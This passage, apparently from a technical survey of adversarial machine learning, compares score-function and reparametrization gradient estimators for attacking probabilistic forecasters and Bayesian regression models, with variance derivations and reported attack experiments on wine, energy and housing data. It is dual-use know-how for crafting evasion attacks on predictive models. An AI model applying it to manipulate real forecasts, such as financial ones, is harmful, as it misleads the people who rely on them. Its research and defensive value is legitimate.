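When σ is constant, the score-function estimate for the whole input is one random number multiplied by the exact vector ∇μ(x). The sign of that number therefore determines whether a step moves every coordinate the right way or every coordinate the wrong way. The number of input coordinates makes no difference here, though it does for an attacker who sees only outputs.

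### Longer forecasts

Suppose the forecaster makes T independent forecasts with the same μ, the perturbation shifts μ in all of them, and the statistic is the last value, y_T. The score of the path is (η₁ + … + η_T)/σ. With a baseline of μ, the score-function estimate is

η_T · (η₁ + … + η_T) = η_T² + η_T · (η₁ + … + η_{T−1}).

The first term has variance 2 and the second has variance T − 1, so the total is T + 1. For 24 steps the total is 25, and averaging 50 samples gives a standard error of 0.71. Without the baseline, the variance increases by Tμ²/σ². When μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this brings the total to 2,425 and the standard error to about 7. The reparametrization estimate is still exactly 1 for every path.

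The variance grows because the 23 earlier scores add noise but no information about y_T. If the statistic is the average of all T values, the estimate with a baseline is the square of a standard normal variable, so its variance is 2 for any T.

A random walk, y_i = y_{i−1} + ση_i, also gives a variance of T + 1, but for a different reason. The perturbation shifts the starting value, so only the first step's density depends on the input, while the later steps add noise to the statistic. The score-function estimator does much worse relative to the slope when the input's influence decays over time. With y_i = 0.9y_{i−1} + ση_i and 24 steps, the true slope is 0.9²⁴, about 0.08, while the variance with a baseline is about 4.2. The attacker needs about 670 samples to make the standard error as small as the slope. Reparametrization gives the exact slope from a single path.

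### Jumps and steep ramps

Now let the statistic be 1 if y is at least 1.05 and 0 otherwise, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.05. The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so the true gradient is the standard normal density at 1 divided by σ, or 0.242/0.05 ≈ 4.84. The reparametrization estimator returns 0 for every sample, as it did for the earlier jump at 0.

The score-function estimate is η/σ when η is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Its mean square is (0.242 + 0.159)/0.05², or 160, where 0.159 is the probability of reaching the threshold. Subtracting the square of the mean, 4.84², leaves a variance of about 137. With 50 samples the standard error is 1.65, which is small enough for an attack.

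An attacker who chose the estimator with the smaller measured variance would choose reparametrization here and never move the input. Making the statistic continuous does not remove this problem. Suppose a straight ramp from 0 to 1 between 1.05 and 1.0501 replaces the jump. The reparametrization estimator is now unbiased, but its derivative is 10,000 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and only about one sample in 2,000 lands on the ramp. Its variance is about 48,000. In roughly 98% of batches of 50 samples, every derivative is zero, so the attacker gets an estimate of 0 and a sample variance of 0, as with the jump.

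### Rapid oscillation

Reparametrization can also be the noisier estimator when the statistic is smooth. For the statistic sin(ky), the reparametrization estimate is k·cos(ky). If kσ is large, the samples spread over many cycles of the wave, so the squared cosine averages about one half and the variance is close to k²/2. The score-function estimate is sin(ky)·η/σ, and in the same case its variance is close to 1/(2σ²), which does not depend on k. The two variances are similar when kσ is near 1, and above that the gap widens as kσ grows, with reparametrization having the larger variance.

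With σ = 0.1 and k = 100, the variances are 5,000 and 50. Neither estimate is useful, because the noise in the forecast averages out the wave and the true gradient, k·exp(−k²σ²/2)·cos(kμ), is only about 10⁻²⁰.

A statistic with a trend as well as a ripple gives a fairer comparison. For y + 0.1·sin(100y), with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the true gradient is almost exactly 1. The ripple's amplitude is equal to the forecast's standard deviation, but its slope reaches 10. The reparametrization variance is 50, while the score-function variance with a baseline of μ is 2.5. With 50 samples, the standard errors are 1.0 and 0.22, so the reparametrization estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time and the score-function estimate almost never does.

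Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern by numerical integration for the functions cos(kx) and exp(−kx²). The reparametrization variance grew with k, while the score-function variance could fall for exp(−kx²). They conclude that no ranking of the estimators holds for every function.

### General bounds

The variance of the reparametrization estimator is at most L², where L is the steepest slope of the statistic. Mohamed and colleagues stress that this bound does not depend on the number of parameters, because differentiating the statistic keeps only the paths through which each parameter affects it. If the statistic has a jump, L is infinite and the bound places no limit on the variance.

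If the statistic never differs from the baseline by more than M, the mean square of the score-function estimate for one Gaussian forecast is at most M²/σ², whatever the slope. If T steps share the perturbation, the bound is TM²/σ². Mohamed and colleagues point out that when the statistic is a sum of D terms, the variance of the estimate is of order D², because every term is multiplied by every score. In the example of T independent forecasts, the estimate for the sum has a variance of 2T² with a baseline.

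As a rough rule, reparametrization is the safer choice when L is smaller than M/σ, meaning that the statistic changes by less than its whole range over one standard deviation of the forecast. This rule comes from worst-case limits, and the actual variances can be far below them.

| Statistic | μ | σ | True gradient | Reparametrization variance | Score-function variance | Score-function variance, mean as baseline |
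|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 102 | 2 |
| y² | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.04 | 114 | 8.1 |
| max(y − 1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 1 if y ≥ 1.05, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.84 | 0, but the mean is 0 too | 137 | 96 |
| y + 0.1·sin(100y) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 102.5 | 2.5 |

For the call option payoff in the third row, reparametrization has about a third of the variance of the score-function estimator with a baseline.

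### Long and chaotic sequences

A statistic that looks smooth as a function of the last output can be very steep as a function of the first. Suppose a network doubles a number at each step and the statistic depends on the sine of the result. After T steps the ripple has frequency k = 2^T. With the same trend and the same 0.1 ripple as before, the reparametrization variance is about 5,200 after 10 steps and 5.5 billion after 20, while the score-function variance remains at 2.5.

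The variance of the reparametrization estimator becomes very large when the slope is large and also differs from path to path, which requires a nonlinear network. If each step just multiplies the value by 1.5 and adds noise, the slope after 24 steps is about 16,800, but every path gives exactly this slope, so the variance is zero.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) simulated a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, over about 30 time steps, and estimated the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the controller's parameters. With 1,000 simulated trajectories, the reparametrization gradient was accurate at some parameter settings. After they shifted the parameters in a fixed direction, its variance became about 400,000 times larger, and they calculated that an accurate estimate would take about 400 million trajectories. The true gradient there was modest,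 which they confirmed in two ways. They used finite differences with a step wide enough to smooth over the fine ripples in the cost, and a score-function estimator, which needed only a few hundred trajectories.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that the variance grew exponentially with sequence length in a simulated walking robot and, at some settings, when they differentiated through the training of a small network. They traced this growth to the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one step's state with respect to the previous state. Backpropagation multiplies together one such matrix per step, so the product grows exponentially if the matrices typically have eigenvalues larger than 1. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the robot controller's initial weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradients did not explode.

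Later work on physics simulation finds the same mechanism but defines more carefully when it applies. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) derives the explosion for networks trained on chaotic systems and attributes it to the Jacobian, not to inaccurate computation. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that in a simulated chain that bounces off a wall once and flies away, the spread of the gradients stayed at its forty-step level for the rest of the simulation, so length alone is not enough to cause the explosion.

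It is unclear how much of this carries over to an attack on a forecaster. Parmas and colleagues suspected that very deep or recurrent networks could have the same problem but had not tested it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked an LSTM, which, as Metz and colleagues note, is designed to keep the Jacobian of its hidden state under control. But that design does not cover the sampled outputs that the forecaster feeds back in. A forecaster whose uncertainty widens slowly with the horizon is probably not chaotic. The attacker can check by measuring the gradient's variance over 5, 10 and 20 steps.

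The usual remedies for exploding gradients are less helpful to an attacker. Clipping limits the size of a gradient, but projected gradient ascent already keeps only the sign. Parmas and colleagues observed that in chaotic regions the gradient's direction becomes essentially random. Truncation, which stops backpropagation every few steps, introduces bias. When Metz and colleagues trained the robot over 400 steps, the full gradient never produced a useful controller, and truncation worked only for a narrow range of lengths.

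### Baselines and leave-one-out averages

Drawing more samples, which can run in parallel, is the simplest way to reduce variance and the standard for judging other methods. A baseline usually reduces variance much more for the same amount of computation, since it adds only one subtraction.

A baseline is a special case of a control variate, which is a quantity with a known mean that the attacker multiplies by a coefficient and subtracts from the estimate. The best coefficient leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the control variate and the original estimate. In the first example, the control variate is the score, η/σ, and ρ² is 100/102, so about 2% of the variance remains.

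The constant baseline that gives the lowest variance is the average of χ(y)·η², not the average of χ(y). When the statistic is y, both averages equal μ. For the jump at 1.05, the average of χ(y)·η² is 0.40 and gives a variance of 73, while the average of χ(y) is 0.16 and gives a variance of 96. With no baseline, the variance is 137.

Subtracting the statistic's mean as a baseline can even increase the variance, as Mohamed and colleagues warn. Suppose the statistic is 1 if the forecast lands between its mean and one standard deviation above, and 0 otherwise. The variance is 0.075/σ² without a baseline and 0.123/σ² with the statistic's mean, 0.34, as the baseline. The best baseline, 0.099, gives 0.065/σ². Samples near the forecast's mean have small scores, so they contribute little noise. A baseline of 0.34 adds more noise to the samples far from that mean than it removes from those in the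 band.

The attacker rarely knows the mean and has to estimate it. If the baseline for each sample is the average over the whole batch, including that sample, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. The leave-one-out average avoids this bias by giving each sample the mean of the other N − 1 as its baseline. When the statistic is y, the leave-one-out estimate is the sample variance of the η's, which has variance exactly 2/(N − 1). With 50 samples the standard error is 0.202, compared with 0.200 when the mean is known, so estimating the baseline increases the variance as much as losing one sample would.

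In a sequence, noise at step i cannot affect earlier values, so the attacker can also drop terms and multiply each step's score only by the values from that step onwards. Parmas and colleagues give this form for sums of costs. For the sum of 24 independent forecasts, it reduces the variance from 1,152 to 324 without changing the mean. It does not reduce the variance for a statistic that depends only on the last value.

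A baseline does not remove independent noise in the statistic. If that noise has variance v, it adds v/σ² to the score-function variance, a term that becomes large when σ is small. This may explain a result from Parmas and colleagues. At their standard noise level, controllers trained with the score function succeeded in 96% of runs, compared with 74% for reparametrization. With the noise variance cut to a hundredth, the success rates were 57% for the score function and 69% for reparametrization.

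### Shared noise, antithetic pairs and conditioning

When an attacker estimates a slope from two forecasts, using the same η in both reduces the variance less if the statistic jumps than it did in the earlier example, where the noise cancelled completely. For the threshold at 1.05, with σ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 between the two means, the slope estimate has variance 3,005 with independent noise and 504 with shared noise. The shared-noise variance is still well above the score function's 137, and it grows as the gap narrows.

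An attacker can also use the same noise at every attack step by fixing the random seed. The reparametrization gradient is then the exact gradient of an average over those draws, and the search can overfit to them. In the cart task at the standard noise level, the success rate for reparametrization fell from 74% to 23% when Parmas and colleagues fixed the seed. Fixing the seed also permits a different kind of optimizer, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

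Antithetic pairs use each η together with −η. When the statistic is y, the paired score-function estimate is η², with no baseline needed. But each pair uses two samples and has variance 2, so 50 samples give a standard error of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for independent samples with a good baseline. Antithetic pairs are therefore most useful when a good baseline is hard to find. For reparametrization, they remove the variance if the statistic is y², because 2(μ + ση) and 2(μ − ση) average to 2μ. But they increase it for the rippling statistic, where a pair has variance 37, compared with 25 for the average of two independent samples, because a cosine takes similar values on both sides of μ = 1.

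For statistics that jump, the method described earlier calculates the last step's probability exactly instead of sampling it. This is an example of conditioning, which never raises the variance. For a 24-step random walk whose statistic is whether the last value is above the starting value, reparametrization with this method has variance 0.017/σ². The score-function estimator with a baseline of one half has variance 0.243/σ², about 15 times as much.

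### Control variates for reparametrization gradients

The reparametrization estimator has no score to subtract, so it needs a different control variate. Miller and colleagues proposed one in 2017, which Mohamed and colleagues derive as follows. Approximate the statistic near μ by a quadratic, using its first and second derivatives there. The gradient of the quadratic's expected value is known exactly, so the attacker subtracts the quadratic's sampled gradient and adds back the exact one. With a coefficient of 1, the estimate becomes

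χ′(y) − (y − μ) · χ″(μ).

If the statistic is y³, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the plain estimate 3y² has variance 0.36 and the corrected one has variance 0.0018, so one corrected sample has about the same variance as the average of 200 plain ones. The correction requires a second derivative through everything that follows the sample.

The method depends on the quadratic approximating the statistic well over the whole spread of the forecast. The quadratic approximates the rippling statistic poorly, and a coefficient of 1 raises the variance from 50 to about 2,600. The best coefficient for that statistic is practically zero, so the method gives almost no reduction in variance in the case where reparametrization would benefit most from one.

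The same quadratic can also replace the constant baseline in the score-function estimator. Mohamed and colleagues tested both uses while fitting a Bayesian logistic regression to a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients. With 50 samples per step, the reparametrization estimator had lower variance and converged faster than the score-function estimator. The quadratic reduced the variance of both, and for the score-function estimator it did better than a running-average baseline. A plain score-function estimator needed 100 samples to match the result reached with the quadratic and 10 samples. This was a smooth, low-dimensional training problem, which favours reparametrization.

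### Combining the estimators

Since both estimators have the same mean, an attacker can average them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For the rippling statistic, if the two estimates are independent, the combined variance is 2.4, barely below the 2.5 of the score-function estimator alone. Averaging mainly protects the attacker from choosing the estimator with the higher variance.

Parmas and colleagues combine the two estimators at every step of the backward pass, so that reparametrization can be used over short stretches of a path even when its variance over the whole path is too high to be useful. In the chaotic region, where the full reparametrization gradient had over a million times the variance of the other estimators, the combination still reduced the variance by 10–50% for batches of up to 250 trajectories.

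The weighting is dangerous when the statistic jumps because it relies on measured variances. For the threshold at 1.05, reparametrization has a measured variance of 0, so it gets all the weight and the combined estimate is 0. The same happens with the steep ramp in 98% of batches. Before combining the two estimators, the attacker should check that they agree on average over a large number of samples, a test that Mohamed and colleagues recommend for any implementation. They suggest starting with 10,000 samples when comparing an estimate with a known answer. With that many samples, the score function estimate in the first example has a standard error of 0.10 without a baseline and 0.014 with one, so an attacker who tests the version without a baseline has to allow for errors of 20% even in correct code.

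## Gradients for forecasts conditioned on an observation and for Bayesian predictions

If a power company's meter fails for an hour, the company may use a forecasting model to estimate that hour's consumption given the later readings. The estimate is an average over the model's possible paths, with weights that depend on those readings. A change to the model's input affects this average by changing both the paths and their weights.

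### Weighting the samples

Let z stand for the observation, q(y|x) for the density of a path y, and q(z|x, y) for the probability that the observation holds on that path. Bayes' rule gives the density of the path given the observation:

q(y|x, z) = q(y|x) · q(z|x, y) / q(z|x).

An attacker can rarely sample from this density directly. Dang-Nhu and colleagues draw N paths from the ordinary forecaster instead, and give path l the weight

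w_l = q(z|x, y_l) / [q(z|x, y₁) + … + q(z|x, y_N)].

The weighted sum of the values χ(y_l) then estimates the conditioned expectation, a method called self-normalized importance sampling. If the observation is a yes-or-no condition, such as the tenth value being at least 3, every path that meets it gets the same weight and the others get zero. If the observation is an exact value, almost no sampled path will match it, so the attacker weights each path in proportion to the density of that value given the path's earlier steps.

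For the reparametrization estimator, Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each path as a function of the input and fixed noise, then differentiate the weighted average, including its weights. Their score-function estimator is the weighted average of χ(y_l)∇log q(y_l|x, z). They derive both estimators but run the conditioned attack only with reparametrization. It succeeded about as often as the attack without an observation. They dropped the score-function estimator because ∇log q(y|x, z) "might require another step of sampling", which they consider too complex.

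### The gradient as a covariance

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and differentiating gives

∇log q(y|x, z) = ∇log q(y|x) + ∇log q(z|x, y) − ∇log q(z|x).

The attacker can compute the first two terms for any sampled path. Call their sum s(y). The last term is the difficult one, because q(z|x) is the total probability of the observation over all paths. But the score of any distribution averages to zero, and this applies to the conditioned distribution too. Writing E_z for an average over that distribution, we get

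∇log q(z|x) = E_z[s(y)].

This is Fisher's identity. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) derives it from the zero-mean score in the same way. The missing term is therefore the average of a quantity that the attacker has already computed, over a distribution that the weighted samples already represent. Substituting it into the score-function estimator gives

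∇E_z[χ(y)] = E_z[χ(y) · (s(y) − E_z[s(y)])] = Cov_z(χ(y), s(y)),

and the estimate from N weighted paths is

Σ_l w_l · (χ(y_l) − χ̄) · s(y_l),

where χ̄ is the weighted average of the statistic. If the statistic also depends directly on the input, as a return does through the last known price, the attacker adds the weighted average of ∇χ.

The score function therefore needs no second round of sampling. The term that concerned Dang-Nhu and colleagues is the same vector for every path. Estimating it from the same paths adds a bias of order 1/N, but the weighted average already has a bias of that order because it is a ratio of two estimates.

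*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) traces versions of the covariance formula back to 1986, in work on how much a Bayesian conclusion depends on the choice of prior. It notes that the formula needs no normalizing constant and proves that differentiating importance weights gives the same estimate as the sample covariance. *poscosea* (2026) uses the formula to measure how much a posterior average depends on a single data point. The application to adversarial inputs is derived from these results, and nobody seems to have tested it in an attack.

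Ścibior and Wood (2021), in *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass*, give the weighted estimate in exactly this form, with χ̄ as an automatic baseline. They also show how to get it from ordinary differentiation software. Adapted to the forecaster, their method samples each path with the gradient blocked and gives it the unnormalized weight

v_l = q(z|x, y_l) · q(y_l|x) / stop_gradient(q(y_l|x)).

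The last two factors cancel in value, so the forecast stays the same, but the numerator still has a gradient. Differentiating Σv_l χ(y_l) / Σv_l gives the covariance estimate.

### A two-step example

Suppose a forecaster produces y₁ = μ + ση₁ and y₂ = y₁ + ση₂, the attacker can shift μ, and we observe y₂ = c. The expected value of the statistic y₁ given this observation is halfway between μ and c, so its true slope with respect to μ is 1/2.

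Each sampled y₁ gets a weight proportional to exp(−(c − y₁)²/(2σ²)). The score-function estimator holds y₁ fixed, so the weight does not depend on μ and s = (y₁ − μ)/σ². Given the observation, y₁ has variance σ²/2, and its covariance with s is (σ²/2)/σ² = 1/2.

For the reparametrization estimator, y₁ moves one for one with μ, which contributes 1 to the slope. The log weight changes at the rate (c − y₁)/σ², whose covariance with y₁ is −1/2, so the total is again 1/2. An attacker who differentiates the paths but treats the weights as constants would get 1, twice the true slope.

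Let V be the weighted sample variance of y₁ in a finite batch. The score-function estimate is V/σ² and the reparametrization estimate is 1 − V/σ². If both use the same samples, their errors are equal and opposite, so they have the same variance and their average is exactly 1/2 in every batch. Reparametrization gave the exact slope when there was no observation, but here it has to estimate the effect of the weights with a covariance.

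If the second step has a different spread τ, the true slope is τ²/(σ² + τ²), the score-function estimate is V/σ², and the reparametrization estimate is 1 − V/τ². The reparametrization error is σ²/τ² times the score-function error. When τ is 10σ, the observation barely constrains y₁, and reparametrization is 100 times as accurate. When τ is σ/10, the observation almost fixes y₁, and the score function is 100 times as accurate. The true slope is then 0.0099. With c = μ and 50 samples, the score-function estimate has a standard error of about 0.003. The reparametrization estimate's is about 0.3, so it often has the wrong sign. So in this example, Dang-Nhu and colleagues' other objection to the score function, its high variance, holds only for loose observations, where τ is greater than σ.

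### How many samples still count

Weighting makes a set of samples less informative. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A standard estimate of it is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

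In the two-step example, with equal spreads and d = (c − μ)/σ, the weights are Gaussian in y₁, so the averages of the weight and of its square can be calculated exactly. The effective share of a large batch is

(√3/2) · exp(−d²/6) ≈ 0.866 · exp(−d²/6).

| d | Chance that y₂ is at least c | Effective share | Effective samples out of 50 | Samples needed for 50 effective ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
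| 0 | 50% | 87% | 43 | 58 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 44% | 22 | 112 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 6.0% | 3 | 831 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.21% | 0.1 | about 23,300 |

When the value in the fourth column is below 1, one path will usually have nearly all the weight. The weighted variance V is then close to zero, so the score-function estimate is close to 0 and the reparametrization estimate is close to 1. Both errors are about as large as the true slope.

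Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 50 samples per attack step. They conditioned on the price after ten days being 1.0008 times the last known price, and the statistic was the return after five days. They chose 1.0008 to roughly balance the buy and sell labels. A ten-day return of 0.08% is ordinary for a share, so probably few of the weights were very small. If the forecast behaves like a random walk with equal steps and the observation is at its centre, the 50 samples have an effective sample size of about 22. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks conditioned on rare observations, such as a crash.

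The attacker can recover most of the lost samples by drawing paths from a different distribution. Suppose the attacker draws y₁ with the same spread but centered on μ + dσ/2, halfway to c, and includes in the weight the ratio of the true density to the sampling density. The effective share then returns to 87% for any d, and at d = 4 the effective number rises from 3 to 43. With the covariance formula, the attacker can treat the sampling distribution as constant even if they chose it using the current input. Ścibior and Wood point out that Fisher's identity gives the same estimator in either case. For a long forecast, choosing a good shift at each step is harder, and a bad choice can make the weights more uneven than with no shift.

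Particle filters address the same problem when observations arrive along the path. They simulate many paths together, and at intervals copy the paths with large weights and drop those with small ones. The copying is a discrete random choice, so it has no useful derivative. *Particle-Based Score Estimation for State Space Model Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses Fisher's identity to avoid differentiating through it. Repeated copying leaves most surviving paths with the same early steps. According to *Efficient Learning of the Parameters of Non-Linear Models using Differentiable Resampling* (2021), this limits the information the gradient estimate gets from the early part of the path. Copying also doesn't help when the only observation is of the last value, because all the weights are equal until then.

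### Yes-or-no observations

Dang-Nhu and colleagues define an observation as a function that returns true or false, so the weight of a path before normalization is either 1 or 0, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The reparametrization estimator averages the derivative of the statistic over the accepted paths, but omits the effect of paths that enter or leave the accepted set as the input changes. Their proof assumes that the sampling path is differentiable, but the result also needs differentiable weights.

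For the one-step forecaster with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the expected forecast given that y is at least 0 was about 0.80. By the covariance formula, its slope with respect to μ is the variance of the accepted samples, which is 0.36. Reparametrization with 0-or-1 weights gives a slope of 1 for every accepted sample.

Reparametrization can also give the gradient the wrong sign. Suppose y₁ = u + ση₁ and y₂ = y₁ + 2u + ση₂, and we condition on y₂ ≥ c, with c currently one standard deviation above the mean of y₂. A small increase in u raises y₁ by the same amount on every path and y₂ by three times as much. Paths with a less extreme η₁ then meet the condition, which lowers the conditional average of y₁. The true slope of this average is 1 − 1.5 × 0.80 = −0.20, but reparametrization gives 1.

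The score-function estimator handles this case correctly. If the threshold depends on the input, for example as a multiple of the last known price, the attacker can avoid a second jump by working with returns, since the threshold is then constant.

To use reparametrization, the attacker can calculate the last step exactly, as for a statistic that jumps. If the observation is that the tenth value is at least 3, the weight becomes Φ((μ(h₁₀) − 3)/σ(h₁₀)), where h₁₀ is the network's state after nine steps. This weight changes smoothly with the input, so the derivative of the weighted average includes the missing effect. If the statistic uses the tenth value, the attacker also has to draw that value from the part of the Gaussian above 3, using a differentiable formula.

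Calculating the last step instead of sampling it also increases the effective sample size. In the original two-step example, only 0.23% of paths have a y₂ at least 4σ above μ. With 0-or-1 weights, 89% of batches of 50 paths contain no such path, which makes the estimate zero divided by zero. Replacing the 0 or 1 with a probability raises the effective share of paths from 0.23% to about 3.1%, which is still under two effective samples out of 50.

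The same idea extends to a barrier option that lapses if the price reaches a level B. At each step, the attacker samples the price from the part of the Gaussian below B and multiplies the path's weight by the probability of being there, Φ((B − μ(h_i))/σ(h_i)). No sampled path reaches B, and the weight is a smooth function of the input. If the condition is instead that the price reaches B, the attacker subtracts the contribution of paths that stay below B from the full expectation.

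### Bayesian predictions and the point attack

For a posterior predictive distribution, the observations are the training data D. When the attacker changes x, the posterior over the parameters θ (the weights and sometimes the noise level) stays the same, and only p(y|x, θ), the distribution of the output given the input and parameters, changes.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe two attacks on such predictions, which they call the point attack and the distribution attack. The point attack moves the expected value m(x) of some function g(x, y), such as the predicted quality of a wine or the profit from selling it, towards a target G. It minimizes (m(x) − G)², whose gradient is

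2 · (m(x) − G) · ∇m(x), with ∇m(x) = E[∇g(x, y) + g(x, y) · ∇log p(y|x, θ)].

The average is over parameters drawn from the posterior and outputs drawn given those parameters. The only score term, ∇log p, comes from the output noise.

Both m(x) and ∇m(x) are expectations, and the product of their sample estimates equals m(x)∇m(x) on average only if the two estimates are independent. Arce and colleagues therefore draw one batch of N samples for m(x) and another of M samples for ∇m(x). The rest of their method is projected gradient descent.

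As with the forecasters, the bias from using a single batch is usually small. For a Gaussian output with g = y and no baseline, the bias is 2μ/N, so the attack settles at G · N/(N + 1), which is 2% short of the target with 50 samples. If the samples are independent, an attacker can remove the bias without a second batch by pairing each sample's gradient with the average of g over the other samples.

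The score term causes more trouble than the bias. Arce and colleagues note that for linear regression with Gaussian noise, reparametrization simplifies the gradient and reduces its variance. With y = θx + ση and g = y, the reparametrization estimate is θ and the score-function estimate is yηθ/σ. If the posterior for θ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and x and σ are both 1, their variances are 0.01 and about 24. As with the forecasters, reparametrization works for any network that predicts a mean and adds Gaussian noise, unless g is discontinuous. For a classifier, the attacker can sum over the classes instead of sampling the label, which removes the output noise exactly.

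### Moving the whole distribution

The distribution attack steers the entire posterior predictive distribution towards a target distribution p_A(y) that the attacker chooses, for instance one with the same mean and four times the variance. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the prediction, a measure of how different two distributions are that is zero when they are identical. This amounts to maximizing the average log-density that the prediction gives to draws from the target. For one such draw y, the gradient is

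∇log p(y|x, D) = E_θ[∇p(y|x, θ)] / E_θ[p(y|x, θ)].

Replacing both expectations with averages over M posterior draws gives a biased estimate, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. By Fisher's identity, this ratio is also an average of ∇log p(y|x, θ), weighting each draw of θ in proportion to p(y|x, θ). The target draw y therefore acts as an observation, and if it lies far from anything the model predicts, very few posterior draws will have non-negligible weight.

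When M is small, the gradient estimate can have the wrong sign on average, as a one-parameter model shows. Let y = θx + η, where θ has a standard normal posterior and x = 1, and let the target draw be y = 3. Increasing x widens the prediction, which makes 3 more likely, and the true gradient of the log-density is 1.75. With a single posterior draw, the estimate is 3θ − θ², which averages −1, so an attacker who followed it to make the model less certain would make it more certain. The mistake is the same as averaging the losses instead of taking the loss of the average prediction. The effective sample size here is only about 19% of the number of posterior draws, as in the two-step example with d = 3.

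Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel Monte Carlo method, adapted from earlier work by Goda and colleagues on designing experiments. Let r_M be the ratio estimated from M posterior draws, and let M₀, 2M₀, 4M₀ and so on be the numbers of draws at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The exact gradient is the average of r at level 0 plus the average change from each level to the next, added up without end. The method estimates this infinite sum in four steps:

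1. Pick a level ℓ at random, with a probability ω_ℓ proportional to 2^(−τℓ), so that high levels are rare.
2. Draw 2^ℓ · M₀ sets of parameters from the posterior and compute the ratio from all of them.
3. At any level above 0, split the draws into two halves, compute the ratio from each half, and subtract the average of these two ratios from the ratio in step 2.
4. Divide the result by ω_ℓ, to make up for how seldom the method picks that level.

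The attacker repeats this R times and averages the results. Each level's correction appears with probability ω_ℓ and is multiplied by 1/ω_ℓ, so every correction has weight one on average.

In the one-parameter model, take M₀ = 1 and τ = 1.5, and suppose that the method picks level 1 and draws θ = 0 and θ = 2. The two halves give ratios of 0 and 2, which average 1. The target's density is about 55 times as high under θ = 2 as under θ = 0, so the ratio from both draws together is 1.96. Dividing the difference of 0.96 by the probability of level 1, which is 0.229, gives an estimate of 4.2.

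Splitting the draws keeps the corrections small. The errors in the two averages that form the ratio cancel to first order between the full set and its halves, which leaves a difference whose mean square typically falls by a factor of four per level. The variance of the estimate is then finite if τ is below 2. The expected number of draws per attack step is finite if τ is above 1, when it equals

R · M₀ · (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1))).

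For τ = 1.5 this is 2.2 · R · M₀, and for τ = 1.25 it is 3.6 · R · M₀. Without the split, the mean square would fall by a factor of only two per level, and no value of τ would keep both the variance and the cost finite. If a few draws dominate the weights, the corrections can shrink more slowly. Arce and colleagues chose τ by trial to balance cost and variance.

The correction is unnecessary when the defender predicts with a fixed set of parameter draws, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the attacker has the same set. The attacker can then compute both averages over the whole set, which gives the exact ratio for the model under attack. The multilevel method is useful when the set is too large to average over at every step, or when the defender can keep drawing new parameters. The latter is possible with variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a distribution that is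 easy to sample.

### Experiments on regression

Arce and colleagues first tested the attacks on a linear regression with two inputs, where exact gradients are available. For both attacks, histograms of the gradient estimates were centred on the exact values. The point attack also matched the best possible perturbation, which for this model points in the direction of the posterior mean of the coefficients.

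The perturbation sizes they report for this test seem too small. They generated the data with coefficients of −1 and 2, and with this much data the posterior mean should be close to these values. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can then shift the prediction by at most √5 · ε, or about 2.24ε. Moving the prediction from −0.5 to the target of 3 should take a length of about 1.57, but they report reaching the target at about 0.3. They may have used a different perturbation scale from the one they state.

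The attack on uncertainty depended on how much the model had left to learn. With 1,000 data points and unrelated inputs, nearly all the predictive variance comes from noise in the data, which changing the input cannot increase. The experiment therefore used only ten training points, and the attack moved most test inputs away from them, to regions where the model is less certain. With 1,000 points and two inputs correlated at about 0.98, a perturbation of length 2 also widened the predictive distribution, because the data barely varied along one direction in input space. The attack also moved the mean, although this was not part of the attacker's goal.

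They then attacked linear regressions on three public datasets: 4,898 white wines with quality scores, 768 buildings with heating loads, and 20,640 Californian districts with house prices. The target of the point attack was twice the average response in the training data. The target of the distribution attack was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction.

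| Dataset | Measure | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Distance of the mean from its target | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Wine | Error against the true response | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
| Wine | KL divergence from the target distribution | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Energy | Distance of the mean from its target | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Energy | Error against the true response | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
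| Energy | KL divergence from the target distribution | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Housing | Distance of the mean from its target | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Housing | Error against the true response | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Housing | KL divergence from the target distribution | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The distances and errors are root mean squares over test inputs. Predicted house prices were by far the easiest to change, and a larger perturbation did not improve the distribution attack on them. For wine, a mean within 1.39 of its target is a predicted quality of about 10, while the qualities in this dataset run from 3 to 8. A linear model can predict values outside that range, but a simple range check would catch them.

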